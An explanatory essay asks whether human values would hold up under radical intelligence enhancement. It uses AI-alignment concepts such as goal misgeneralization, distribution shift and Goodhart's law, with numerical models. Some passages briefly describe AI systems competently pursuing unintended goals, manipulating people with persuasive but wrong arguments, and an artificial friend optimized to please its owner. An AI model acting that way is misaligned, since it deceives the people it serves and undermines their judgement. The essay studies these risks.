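# Whether human values would hold up with far greater ability and unfamiliar options

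## The question and the terms it needs

Human intelligence amplification means raising people's thinking ability well beyond its natural level, by genetic, surgical or other means. Some advocates want it because they expect AI companies to build systems more capable than any human, and they doubt that today's researchers can make such systems reliably pursue what people want (the alignment problem). They hope that much cleverer people could solve this problem. The plan assumes that those people would still want broadly good things. Moralists have long asked how power affects character, but the worry about enhanced people has a newer source in machine learning, where systems that behave well under familiar conditions can go wrong under unfamiliar ones, sometimes while still acting very competently.

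### The proposal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with present methods would wipe out humanity. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement, compares today's alignment researchers to alchemists, who could not tell an apparent method for making gold from a real one. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people a step or two smarter than Albert Einstein or John von Neumann might catch themselves rationalizing and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they do not. Such people would still need years or decades, so the plan begins with a halt to frontier AI development.

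Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician, spent seven years on the problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and concluded that neither he nor anyone else alive is clever enough to solve it (Mother Jones, 2026). In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to build a case for editing the genes of human embryos. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a target of many people with cognitive ability seven standard deviations above the mean, nominally an IQ of 205 on a scale with a standard deviation of 15. Natural variation would produce about one such person in a trillion births, and only about a hundred billion humans have ever lived.

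Benson-Tilsen reviews brain implants, transplanted neurons and computer emulation of brains, but he thinks the method that will work is selecting or editing embryos. It relies on a polygenic score, a weighted count of the many genetic variants that go with higher IQ. Existing scores account for a little over 12% of the variation in IQ between people, so the correlation between score and IQ is the square root of 0.12, or about 0.35, which he rounds down to a third. If selection or editing could raise an embryo's score by ten standard deviations, its expected IQ would rise by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. From an average starting point, that is less than half of the rise needed to reach seven standard deviations. The calculation also assumes that the effects of the variants keep adding up far outside the range in which anyone has measured them.

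Clinics cannot do anything like this today. Mother Jones cites a 2019 calculation in the journal *Cell* that parents who screen five embryos for IQ can expect a gain of about 2.5 points. Nucleus, a company that sells such screening, uses a model that projects a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026). However, a difference among embryos is not an average gain, and critics question the model's accuracy. Embryo editing is further from clinical use. Australia, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all prohibit it for reproductive purposes. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, describes a New York company, Origin Genomics, that is still using cells to test its technology for repairing disease genes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which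 distributes the philanthropy of the investor Jaan Tallinn, nevertheless planned to give $2–4 million in 2026 to work on human self-enhancement, in part so that people can keep pace with AI.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen defends human intelligence amplification with a reversal test. He reasons that making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger from AI, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one, so more intelligence would probably help. The test rests on a simpler belief that people with more power get more of what they value. He allows for exceptions, such as the people who sold leaded petrol.

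That conviction is reassuring only if what people value is good and stays good. Yudkowsky and Soares, who favour modest and slow enhancement, say that humans come "pre-aligned", because the smartest people have the same basic prosocial motivations as everyone else. They base this on the natural range of ability, which the plan is to go beyond. The AI researcher Beren Millidge objects in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) that we have no particularly strong evidence about how human values would fare so far outside that range.

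### Values, and what it means for them to generalize

A person's values are the things she cares about for their own sake and would stand by after thinking about them. Passing wants and habits don't count. A man trying to quit smoking wants a cigarette, reaches for his lighter out of habit, and values his daughter's happiness. He would gladly lose the craving, but would be horrified to lose his concern for his daughter. Values are also distinct from intelligence. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems that require thinking, and distinguishes it from kindness, conscientiousness and emotional regulation. A method that added 30 or 50 IQ points, the scale he has in mind, might leave those traits unchanged.

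Distribution shift is a change from the situations that shaped a mind to situations of a different kind. Someone who learned to drive on dry roads experiences it when they first drive in snow. The phrase comes from machine learning, where the distribution is the range of cases that a system learns from. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives the example of a system that learned from its training images to classify tumours photographed with a ruler as malignant. Such a system fails on more varied images, because the presence of a ruler doesn't determine whether a tumour is malignant.

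Values generalize when they still guide people well in situations unlike those in which they formed. For example, a child learns to be honest about broken plates and unfinished homework. If the same concern leads her, thirty years later, to report a safety flaw that her employer would rather keep quiet, her honesty has generalized to a kind of situation nobody taught her about.

Misgeneralization occurs when a person or an artificial agent in a new situation competently pursues something other than what the person would endorse or the agent's designer intended. For example, a man who grew up poor saves every penny to keep his family safe. At sixty he is rich, but he still skillfully saves every penny while his children go without dental treatment. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an artificial agent with a similar problem. It learned to collect keys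 in a game where keys open boxes, and in a new version of the game it kept collecting them efficiently when most were no longer useful.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) includes competence in its definition of the term. The system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting but behave in a way that fits a different goal. A driver who skids in the snow does not meet this definition, because he still has the same aim but has lost the skill to achieve it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and colleagues, 2021) explains that competent failures may be more dangerous because an agent that has lost its skills may simply do nothing useful, whereas one that keeps them can use them to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. The question is therefore especially pressing for enhanced people, who would be good at pursuing whatever goals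 they had.

### Four changes under one name

"Greater capability" covers four changes that can happen separately. Joan, a hypothetical district nurse in her forties, looks after her mother, hates lying, and gives a little each month to a food bank.

Suppose an uncle leaves her two hundred million pounds. She now has more options, but her brain and opinions are the same as the day before. She can fund the food bank permanently, buy the hospital, or never speak to her difficult brother again, and she has to make decisions she didn't face when she had less money.

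Suppose Joan doesn't have the money but is far better at thinking, with her feelings unchanged. She could follow long arguments, foresee consequences several steps ahead, and notice where two of her principles conflict. She might conclude that her monthly gift would do more good elsewhere. She would also be better at finding reasons for whatever she already wanted to do.

No known procedure would do this so cleanly. A real one would alter her brain, and brain tissue does more than one job. An implant that sharpened her memory might also flatten her moods or weaken her sympathy, for reasons unrelated to any argument she had considered. Benson-Tilsen thinks brain emulation carries the greatest danger of distorting values, partly because the structures beneath the cortex, which he calls "especially value-laden", are harder to model accurately. Embryo editing raises a different difficulty because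 there is no earlier Joan to compare with the later one, so the question is whether an edited child would acquire ordinary adult values at all.

Finally, Joan might gain the power to edit her own motives. She could turn down her impatience with her mother, her grief when her mother dies, or the guilt that keeps her giving to the food bank. She would then be using her present values to choose her future ones, and one bad choice could remove the feeling that would have made her regret it. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* is hopeful about this power. It argues that people can guard against value drift (gradual change in values that the earlier person would not have chosen) better than laboratories can guard against it in AI systems, because people can observe their own motives, and that they should get better at it as their intelligence and introspection improve. This argument depends on Joan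 wanting to keep her present values, and she could edit that desire too.

Editing embryos would bring several of these changes at once. An edited child would have a different brain and greater thinking ability from the start, would probably gain money and influence as an adult, and might help invent ways to edit motives.

### Why the evidence is indirect

No one has yet radically enhanced a human being. In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, but Mother Jones reports that he altered a single gene, to try to make them immune to HIV rather than more intelligent. Millidge estimates that the technology will take 15 to 30 years to mature and that the children will need another 20 to grow up. If he is right, the first large groups of enhanced adults are at least 35 years away.

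Researchers can run the experiment on artificial agents. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of agents from more than 100 different training pipelines, each in over 250 environments unlike those of its training, to see whether the training would predict the behaviour. For people there are only natural experiments, and each isolates roughly one of the four changes on a modest scale. Lottery winners get new options while their brains stay the same, though their money mostly buys things that other rich people have already bought. The profoundly gifted have unusual thinking ability, but they have had it since childhood and it lies within the human range. Brain stimulation and surgery physically alter the brain, but usually one that is already ill, and they seldom improve thinking ability. The nearest evidence on the power to edit one's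 own motives concerns the limited changes that people choose, or say they would choose. None of these cases shows what the changes would do in combination, and a person whose character would withstand either sudden wealth or a slight loss of sympathy might not withstand both together.

### Values that change and values that misguide

Joan's enhancement could go wrong because her values change. She might come to find slower people tedious and gradually stop caring what happens to them. A psychologist who interviewed her before and after could in principle detect this, and the earlier Joan would object if she could see it coming. Not every change in values is a failure, since people also outgrow prejudices and are glad of it afterwards.

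Her values could also stay the same and give her bad guidance. Joan has always wanted to relieve suffering. On her rounds that means morphine, clean dressings and some company, and it doesn't matter whether she ultimately cares about the absence of pain or about people's lives going well, because the same acts serve both. If she acquires the means to redesign nervous systems, the two goals call for different acts, since the quickest way to end suffering might be to make people incapable of minding anything. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for the corresponding situation in AI, in which two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour outside it. Before Joan had this ability, there may have been no fact about which goal she held, because nothing in her life had required her to choose. The psychologist's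 interviews would not reveal the problem, because she would give the same sincere answers both times.

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen gives the analogy of a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength. The child would do little harm if it also had an adult's self-control, but without it the result would be a disaster, even though the child wants only what it wanted the day before. Surgery that left Joan's feelings intact would protect her from losing her values, but not from the danger of gaining ability without the self-control to match.

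### Four views

People disagree about whether human values would hold up with far greater ability and unfamiliar options. The most pessimistic view is that human values suit ordinary human life and fail outside it. A second view is that reflection, the deliberate examination and revision of one's own values in light of arguments, cases and feelings, will correct values as situations change. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* holds that reflection tracks humanity's correct values fairly well. A third view is that innate drives keep values stable however clever a person becomes. These drives are genetically specified reactions that make some things feel good or bad, such as hunger, pain, sympathy and the wish for approval. The last view is that similar minds keep similar values, so a somewhat modified human raised in a somewhat modified society would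 still care about roughly the right things. A person can hold several of these views at once, or apply one to only some changes. For example, innate drives might keep a lottery winner's values stable but not those of someone whose drives a surgeon has altered.

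## The view that values fitted to ordinary life fail outside it

Pessimists about human values accept that most people behave decently most of the time, but credit much of this to circumstances. Almost every choice Joan makes resembles one that she or someone else has made before. Her values took shape around such choices, so they might guide her badly, or not at all, when she faces something new.

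### Human safety problems

Wei Dai, a computer engineer best known for an early proposal for digital money, put this argument in machine-learning terms in 2018. Learned systems do badly under distribution shift, when inputs differ from the data they were trained on. They are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to make them fail, such as a photograph altered imperceptibly so that a classifier mistakes one animal for another. Dai saw no reason to expect human value judgements to be free of these weaknesses, and called the resulting dangers "human safety problems".

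He was mainly worried about AI that sincerely tries to help. Such a system might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, and applying their values would then produce essentially random answers. It might offer them pleasures that some part of their motivation can't resist, like much stronger versions of today's video games and social media. While working out what someone most wants, it might consider so many possibilities that it finds one that exploits a flaw in her judgement. It might also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. An enhanced person could do most of this to herself, since anyone able to invent such new options and arguments could also invent ones that fool her.

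Dai came to think that humans behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations, and badly in the situations all around it. If he is right, giving anyone great power is dangerous, because power puts people in situations outside that region.

He also expected deliberate attacks, and thought the attackers would have the advantage. A manipulator can easily check whether a target has adopted the desired opinion, and can improve the method until it works. The target has the much harder task of distinguishing manipulation from useful information. She could refuse to listen to anyone, but then she would miss the conversations that might improve her values. People with simple, fixed values would lose less from this isolation than people who are still unsure what is right.

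One critic objected that gut feeling protects people from bad theories, for example by leading them to reject a grand theory of society that recommends killing a whole class of people. Dai answered with an example in which gut feeling gives little guidance. Suppose your computer is so powerful that seemingly sentient creatures have evolved by accident inside a game you are playing. May you shut the game down? Does it matter whether you save it first, or whether you ever mean to resume it? What if you can't save the game, but could recreate the same creatures from the random number that started it? What if many other copies are running elsewhere in the galaxy, or two identical copies are running on your own computer and you want to stop one of them? Dai also asks whether you must prevent the creatures' suffering, or even give them happier lives than they would naturally have.

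The questions are hard because they separate losses that always occur together when a person dies. Death ends someone's experiences, takes away her future, and destroys an individual whom nobody can replace. If no one resumes a saved game, the creatures in it lose their future, but all the information about them survives. If the player stops one of two identical copies, that copy's experiences end, but the other goes on having the same ones. People who are horrified by killing have never needed to know which of these losses horrifies them. Never shutting anything down isn't safe either, because if the creatures don't matter in the way the player fears, he could waste resources that would have created more value elsewhere.

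The example is a good reason to think that intuitions can fail to guide people, but it doesn't show that people would then behave badly. Someone who knows she is confused can wait, ask others, or choose something she can undo later. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Dai that explicit reasoning should often let people notice when they are in an unfamiliar situation. Cases in which people feel no confusion are more dangerous. Dai suggests that many ineffective charities work like adversarial examples, by appealing to the part of the mind that judges whether an action is helping. Their donors feel that they are doing good, so they have no reason to stop and think.

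### Millidge's argument about enhanced people

In November 2025 Beren Millidge applied similar worries to people whom genetic selection or editing had made far more intelligent. If each enhanced child cost $100,000, a trillion dollars, roughly what companies spend on AI data centres, would pay for about ten million of them a year, which is about the number of births in China. He argues that such people would soon dominate science and the economy, and everyone else would depend on their decisions.

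He then argues that ordinary human motives are a poor starting point. People want power, pleasure and status for themselves, and these desires often conflict with the general good. Clever sociopaths can plan complex betrayals, and even people with decent values tend to become worse when they have great wealth or power for a long time.

Millidge then asks whether anyone could prevent this. Clinics could try to select embryos for kindness as well as intelligence, but they would need to know in detail how genes affect character. Researchers learn this from correlations in existing populations, which contain very few people at the extremes and none beyond them. Testing a set of genes by creating a child would take about 20 years and raise ethical problems. Each child would also turn out differently, so success with one would not guarantee success with the next. Millidge sees no acceptable way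 to respond if a tenth of them became brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. He thinks AI is an easier case because researchers can inspect, copy and retrain it.

Finally, he denies that being human guarantees good values in new conditions. Human values have changed so much over the centuries that many earlier societies would see today's as a moral decline. He also argues that people learn the morals they most admire, such as selflessness towards strangers, mainly from their culture, and that these morals often conflict with their innate desires. Enhanced people would therefore have no special inborn access to the right values.

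This last argument partly undermines his pessimism. If children learn their best values from other people, clinics wouldn't need to find the genes for those values, and enhanced children who grew up in a decent society might learn them as ordinary children do. Millidge could reply that children often reject what adults teach them, and that very clever ones might be better at pretending to agree. The argument from selfish motives also concerns a danger that exists without any distribution shift, because an ambitious man who takes more once he has the power may be pursuing what he always wanted.

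### Sugar and contraception

Pessimists often appeal to evolutionary mismatch, which occurs when a trait that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce has different effects in a new environment. For most of human history, sweet foods such as ripe fruit and honey were scarce, and people who liked them got energy they needed. People still like sweetness now that soft drinks are cheap, and this contributes to obesity and tooth decay.

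Sugar is good evidence that innate drives can mislead people in new conditions, but weaker evidence that values can. A man who drinks two litres of cola a day usually doesn't care about sweetness for its own sake, and would be glad to lose the craving. He regrets the cola because he values his health, as much as his ancestors valued theirs. But he may keep drinking it. Good values don't protect people from a strong enough drive, and someone with far greater ability could invent things that are harder to resist than cola.

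Natural selection favoured sexual desire because it led to children, but contraception lets people satisfy the desire without having any. In many countries, people have too few children to replace the population. This would be a clear example of misgeneralization only if reproduction were the goal, but natural selection has no goals, and few people want as many descendants as possible. Couples who use contraception generally get what they want, such as intimacy and time for the children they already have, so by their own standards their values have held up well with the new technology.

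Contraception does show that a process can shape a mind without giving it the aim that the process seemed to serve. This should worry anyone who plans to create enhanced people for a purpose. The children might grow up with values that serve them well but have no interest in making AI safe.

### How similar values could come apart

A more abstract argument concerns what happens when someone searches very hard for the best option by a slightly wrong standard. It relies on Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes several ways this can happen. In regressional Goodhart, the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. In extremal Goodhart, the search goes outside the range where the correlation holds.

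The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies the extremal version to people in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024). Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a future missing just one of its ingredients could be worthless. If its inhabitants never got bored, for example, they might repeat a single perfect experience forever. If they didn't care about contact with reality, they might spend their lives in machines that simulate happiness. He uses this argument to explain why AI with nearly human values would still be dangerous. But Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would endorse futures of both kinds. By Yudkowsky's standards, these friends would be like the "paperclippers" of AI safety thought experiments, which convert the universe into paperclips.

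Carlsmith gives other pairs of very similar people who would want very different futures. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians only want to prevent suffering. They agree about painkillers and famine relief, but with unlimited power the first might fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it. Two classical utilitarians might disagree about which pleasure is best. Carlsmith extends this reasoning until each person can trust only herself, and only at this moment, since reading a book might change her values slightly. He takes this conclusion as a sign that something in the premises needs to change, and says that a good argument for fragility would have to explain when and why the correlation breaks down.

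Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, describes how people could have different values without noticing. The person with the strongest arms usually has a strong grip, but not the strongest. The same is true of measures of happiness. Scandinavian countries come first if researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries if they ask about positive emotions, and African countries if they ask how meaningful life is. A child who learns the word "happy" from obvious cases, such as a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in constant pain, never has to decide whether it means satisfaction with life, positive emotion or meaning. Alexander thinks people learn morality from obvious cases too, so their moral systems agree about theft and charity but diverge at the extremes.

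### What the numbers show

A simple model shows how much harm an imperfect standard does. Let U be the true value of an option and V the value somebody pursues. In Joan's case, U might be what she would endorse after careful thought and V what she acts on. In Carlsmith's comparison, U would be one person's values and V another's. Suppose U and V are both standard normal, so the average option scores 0 and about two-thirds score between −1 and 1. Suppose also that the correlation between U and V is 0.9. Joan looks at n options and takes the one with the highest V.

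*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the average score of the best of n such options, (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴. By this formula, the best available U averages about 1.54 for ten options, 3.24 for a thousand, and just under 4.9 for a million. The highest V has the same average. In this model an option's expected U is 0.9 times its V, so on average Joan gets 90% of the best available U however many options she considers.

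| Number of options | Best available U | U of the option with the highest V | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.39 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.37 | 0.49 |

Her loss grows with the number of options, but so does the value of what she gets. Even if the correlation between U and V is only 0.5, the option with the highest V out of a million would have an average U of about 2.4, which is more than the highest U she could expect among ten options.

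Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern benign. As the search becomes more extreme, the remaining options all have similarly high V scores, so the correlation between U and V among them falls towards zero. But their average U keeps rising, so a weak correlation at the top doesn't by itself make extreme choices bad.

That would take a further problem. For example, the correlation between U and V could disappear outside the familiar range. Suppose that 999,000 of Joan's million options are familiar and follow the model above, and the other thousand are new. Among the new options, U is independent of V and still averages 0, but V varies three times as widely. The highest V will be about 4.9 among the familiar options and about 9.7 among the new ones. Joan will almost certainly pick a new option, and on average it will be no better than one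 she picked at random. Yet the correlation between U and V across all million options is about 0.90, so a test on a random sample would probably miss the problem.

This result depends on the wider spread. If V varied no more among the new options than among the familiar ones, the best of the new ones would score only about 3.2, and Joan would nearly always choose a familiar one. Unfamiliar options do the most damage when they look better than anything familiar. Sweetened drinks, for example, are sweeter than most fruit and easier to get.

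Collapse can also occur without a separate group of strange options, if the errors in V are sometimes enormous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the errors, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider errors that are independent of the true value. If the errors have light enough tails and the true value has no upper limit, choosing options with ever higher scores produces ever more true value. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true value, the average true value of the chosen options returns to that of an unselected option as their scores rise.

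Suppose that V is U plus an independent error, and that an error ten times as large is only a thousand times as rare. (With a normal distribution, an error of ten standard deviations is more than a billion trillion times as rare as an error of one.) If these errors are scaled so that the correlation between U and V is again 0.9, Joan still chooses fairly well from ten options. With a million options, the largest error is typically about 60, while the best U is still below 5. She therefore picks the option with the largest error, and its U is on average close to zero.

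The results can be worse still if large errors tend to go with low true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of this in which the search drives the true value to its minimum. A human parallel might be an artificial friend that is always available and agreeable because it has no life of its own. As it gets better at pleasing its owner, it offers less of what she wanted from friendship.

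### Whether human values meet these conditions

Alexander doubts that his own metaphor fits morality. Someone with an exceptional grip still has fairly strong arms, as in the first model. But a religious believer would see turning the universe into euphoric nervous tissue as an abomination, not the second-best outcome, so the model's correlation breaks. Alexander prefers to compare moral systems to the train lines around San Francisco, which share the same track for several stations and then go to opposite ends of the region.

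This view is plausible for moral theories that people follow without limit, but few people live by such a theory. Alexander says he wants to follow all the lines at once and finds the far end of each repugnant. That repugnance is a practical protection because it gives a person who feels it a reason to turn back, but it doesn't provide another direction to take. He suspects that any rule, if extended indefinitely, would violate much of what people mean by morality.

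The happiness surveys are less alarming. Whether Finland or Costa Rica ranks higher depends on the measure, but both do far better than North Korea on all of them. These real differences between ordinary societies seem to fit the model in which most of the value survives.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith cites, also objects to the fragility claim. Systems that learn to generate faces almost never leave out the nose, even though a face without one hardly looks human. The errors that would be disastrous may not be the ones that learning tends to produce. Similarly, people who grew up among other people might disagree about how important friendship is relative to achievement, but hardly any see no value in either.

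There is less evidence about the tails of human errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two of the reward models that developers use to score AI systems' answers. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although the tests did not measure the errors directly. Testing people in the same way would be hard, because a questionnaire with a 0-to-10 scale cuts off the extremes that matter.

The tails plausibly depend on what a person values. Joan's mistakes about her own comfort are limited by how comfortable or uncomfortable she can be. If she adds up value across everyone she affects, her mistakes grow with their number. Suppose she wrongly believes that a computer program is slightly happy whenever it runs. This hardly matters with one program, but if she could run a trillion, it might outweigh everything else she cares about. Great ability with impartial concern is therefore more likely to meet the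 condition than great wealth with ordinary tastes.

### Good enough, and enough of each thing

Real people often satisfice, which means they take an option that seems good enough instead of searching a million for the best. In the model with a thousand strange options, suppose Joan picks at random from all options with a V of at least 2. She has only about a 1% chance of picking a strange one, and the average U of her choice is about 2.1, whereas searching for the highest V would give her an average U of about 0. But if she accepts nothing below a V of 4, her chance of picking a strange option rises to about three-quarters. Satisficing therefore protects people with moderate standards, but an enhanced person with far better options might well raise hers.

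People also have many values, and most of these have diminishing returns. A second holiday in a year adds less than the first. As a result, small errors about how much each value matters do little harm. Suppose that Joan has 100 hours to divide between relieving her patients' pain and keeping them company, and that the value of each is proportional to the square root of the hours she spends on it. Company actually matters 10% more than pain relief, but she believes pain relief matters 10% more than company. She will spend about 55 hours on pain relief and 45 on company, and lose less than 1% of the value she could have achieved.

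If she stopped caring about company, she would spend all 100 hours on pain relief and lose about a third of the value. She would lose all of it if no amount of pain relief could make up for complete loneliness, and Yudkowsky thinks of ingredients such as boredom and contact with reality in this way. Diminishing returns therefore protect well against getting the balance between values slightly wrong, but poorly against losing one of them. An operation that removed Joan's sympathy would be more dangerous than an argument that persuaded her to give it a little less weight.

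Some values might also be missing already. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a single flaw could remove most of the future's potential value even if everyone alive today got most of what they want for themselves. Satisfied people might never notice such a flaw. Few possible futures are nearly ideal, but people could still be likely to reach one if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers were trying to build them. The models above leave out this deliberate aiming, since Joan never checks whether V is a good guide to U.

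Diminishing returns are also weaker for impartial aims than for personal ones. Someone who wants a pleasant life soon has enough money for it, but someone who wants to end suffering has as much reason to help the billionth person as the first. Carlsmith mentions the hope that selfish desires will be satisfied early and that impartial ones will then guide what people do, but he calls this a convenient hypothesis that needs evidence. If the hypothesis is true, enhanced people would be less greedy, but they would put more of their effort into the aims most likely to be pursued to extremes.

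Carlsmith himself expects many people would do far better than a paperclipper, even with unlimited power. He also thinks the unlimited power is as much of a problem as the values. People with different values have lived together partly because laws, rivals and the need to cooperate have stopped any one of them from remaking the world. Enhanced people would still face those limits if many others had similar ability, but a small group far more capable than everyone else might not.

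## The view that reflection corrects values as situations change

People question the standards by which they choose, although the models in the last section assumed that Joan never does. When someone notices that a principle she accepts clashes with her judgement about a particular case, she can change either one, and the change will guide her in later cases. People have formed opinions in this way about organ donation and online privacy, which no instinct evolved to deal with. If reflection is reliable, enhanced people could use it to extend their values to whatever situations they meet.

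### Reflective equilibrium

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the standard account of this process in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts from her considered judgements, the ones she makes confidently when she is calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. She looks for principles that would explain them. Usually no principle fits them all, so she either amends the principle or gives up a judgement that conflicts with it. She goes back and forth until her principles and judgements fit together, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium. A new case or argument can upset it, and then she has to start again.

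Wei Dai's computer game, with its seemingly sentient creatures, is a good test of the method. Suppose the player, Joan, assumes that the creatures really are sentient. She is sure that killing a sleeping patient painlessly is wrong, but that anaesthetizing a patient for surgery is fine. One principle that explains both judgements is that you may interrupt someone's experiences only if they will later resume. Under this principle, Joan may save the game and close it only if she later resumes it. Never resuming it would be like never waking a patient from anaesthesia. Joan has little feeling about a file on a disk, so her instincts alone would not have led her to this conclusion.

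Next she considers stopping one of two identical copies of the game. Her principle rules this out, because the experiences in that copy won't resume. But she can't see who would be worse off, since the creatures in the other copy have the same memories and plans. She therefore decides that killing is wrong because it ends someone's memories and plans, and under this new principle she may stop the duplicate.

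The new principle also applies to Joan's work, where it implies that killing a patient with advanced dementia, who has lost most of her memories and all of her plans, would hardly matter. Joan has nursed such patients and is certain this is false. She revises the principle again and decides that killing can be wrong in two separate ways. It can end an individual, and it can deprive someone of experiences she would have enjoyed. Stopping the duplicate is wrong only in the second way, so it is less bad than deleting the only copy, but Joan would still need a good reason to do it. She began with no opinion about the game and now has a fairly detailed one, and her confidence about real patients kept her from accepting a simple principle with a terrible implication.

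### Extending concepts to new cases

In an essay, Carlsmith describes what he calls human-like philosophy as a way of handling distribution shift. Familiar cases are like the data used to train a machine-learning system, and philosophy helps people decide how to go on when they meet cases unlike those. Philosophers propose an analysis of a concept and then test it on unusual cases. For example, they might define knowledge as justified true belief, and then consider a woman who happens to read the right time from a stopped clock. Her belief is true and justified, but she hardly seems to know the time.

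Carlsmith thinks there may often be no objectively correct way to go on, even though people care a great deal about which way they take. In his example, two people with the same values might refine the relevant concepts differently and reach opposite verdicts on using pigs in medical experiments. A verdict may be right for a particular person only because it comes from her own way of reflecting, which she probably can't describe.

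If so, an enhancement could change the conclusions Joan draws from her values without changing the values themselves. For example, if it had made her care more about the simplicity of a theory, she might have kept her neat principle about memories and plans and dismissed her certainty about dementia patients as sentiment. Carlsmith observes that it isn't always clear whether two philosophers started with different concepts or extended the same concept in different ways. A psychologist who examined Joan before and after the enhancement would have the same difficulty.

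Carlsmith is fairly relaxed about many of the hard cases. A person who values life might wonder whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive. There may be no answer, but the features that make this unclear probably also make the pattern matter less to her. People constantly get philosophical questions wrong, including everyday ones about what counts as dishonest, and they usually have a chance to recover. Carlsmith worries more about mistakes that permanently set people on the wrong path. Some doubtful cases also have high stakes. Joan might be very unsure whether a creature in her game can suffer, but if it can, its suffering is no milder because of her doubt.

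### Rohin Shah's reply to Wei Dai

Shah was a graduate student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley when CHAI's *Rohin Shah Featured on AI Alignment Podcast* (2018) announced an interview with him about value alignment in December 2018. Around that time, he and Dai discussed human safety problems online. Shah agreed with much of Dai's argument and had been applying the idea of distribution shift to many things since about May. He expected people's quick, intuitive value judgements to be "horribly wrong" anywhere outside current environments.

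But he thought Dai's comparison with machine learning was weaker than it seemed, because people can reason explicitly and can know what they do and don't know. Explicit reasoning helps them notice when a situation is unfamiliar, and it has already worked well in environments very different from the one humans evolved in. The image classifiers of the time, by contrast, could fail on pictures almost identical to ones they had been trained on.

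The record is impressive, but most of its clearest successes are in science and engineering, where people find out when they are wrong, as when a bridge built on a bad theory falls down. As Carlsmith points out, ethics provides no such feedback. People can learn how moral opinion has changed and where it has settled, but they can't learn from this whether it is right. Good reasoning about facts still helps, because many bad moral judgements depend on false beliefs. Into the 1980s, surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they believed that newborns barely felt pain. Doctors who learned otherwise didn't need new values to see that this was wrong. Joan's question about the duplicate is harder, since she could know every fact about the game and still not know what to do.

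Dai accepted that explicit reasoning might eventually reach correct judgements if people had enough time and could discuss things with well-meaning people. He expected it to be wrong often in the meantime, and thought that perhaps only the small fraction of people who are especially good at it would ever succeed. This is mildly encouraging about enhanced people, who would presumably be in that fraction. However, Shah agreed with Dai, on balance, that persuasive but wrong arguments are probably adversarial examples for reasoning.

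### Intuition and reasoning as checks on each other

Dai himself suggested a partial defence. Intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, and people feel confused when the two disagree. Joan's certainty about her dementia patients checked her reasoning when it stopped her from accepting a bad principle. At other times reasoning corrects intuition, as when someone realizes that her disgust at a harmless custom comes only from unfamiliarity.

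Checking intuition and reasoning against each other fails if both are wrong in the same direction. This often happens in motivated reasoning, where a person looks for reasons to believe what suits her. A rich man who dislikes giving money away may feel that he has earned every penny, and then find an argument that charity harms the poor. The check also fails if a person is so confident in either intuition or reasoning that it overrides the other. Dai mentioned Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as possible examples of people getting past this check in others. He thought it might stop most human manipulators, but doubted that it would survive much stronger pressure, such as an AI system searching for the argument most likely to persuade a particular person.

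He wondered whether anyone had tried a similar defence in machine learning. Shah replied that combining several neural networks mostly doesn't help, because an image that fools one tends to fool the others. Methods that work quite differently, such as comparing a new image with the most similar known ones, seemed more robust. By analogy, intuition is a useful check on reasoning only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. The rich man's self-interest misleads both, so he would do better to consult someone who gains nothing if he keeps the money.

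Enhancement might also upset the balance between Joan's reasoning and her feelings. If she became far better at constructing arguments while her feelings stayed the same, she could explain away more and more of her unease. People who think instinct is safer than reflection would see this as a reason to trust her feelings over her arguments.

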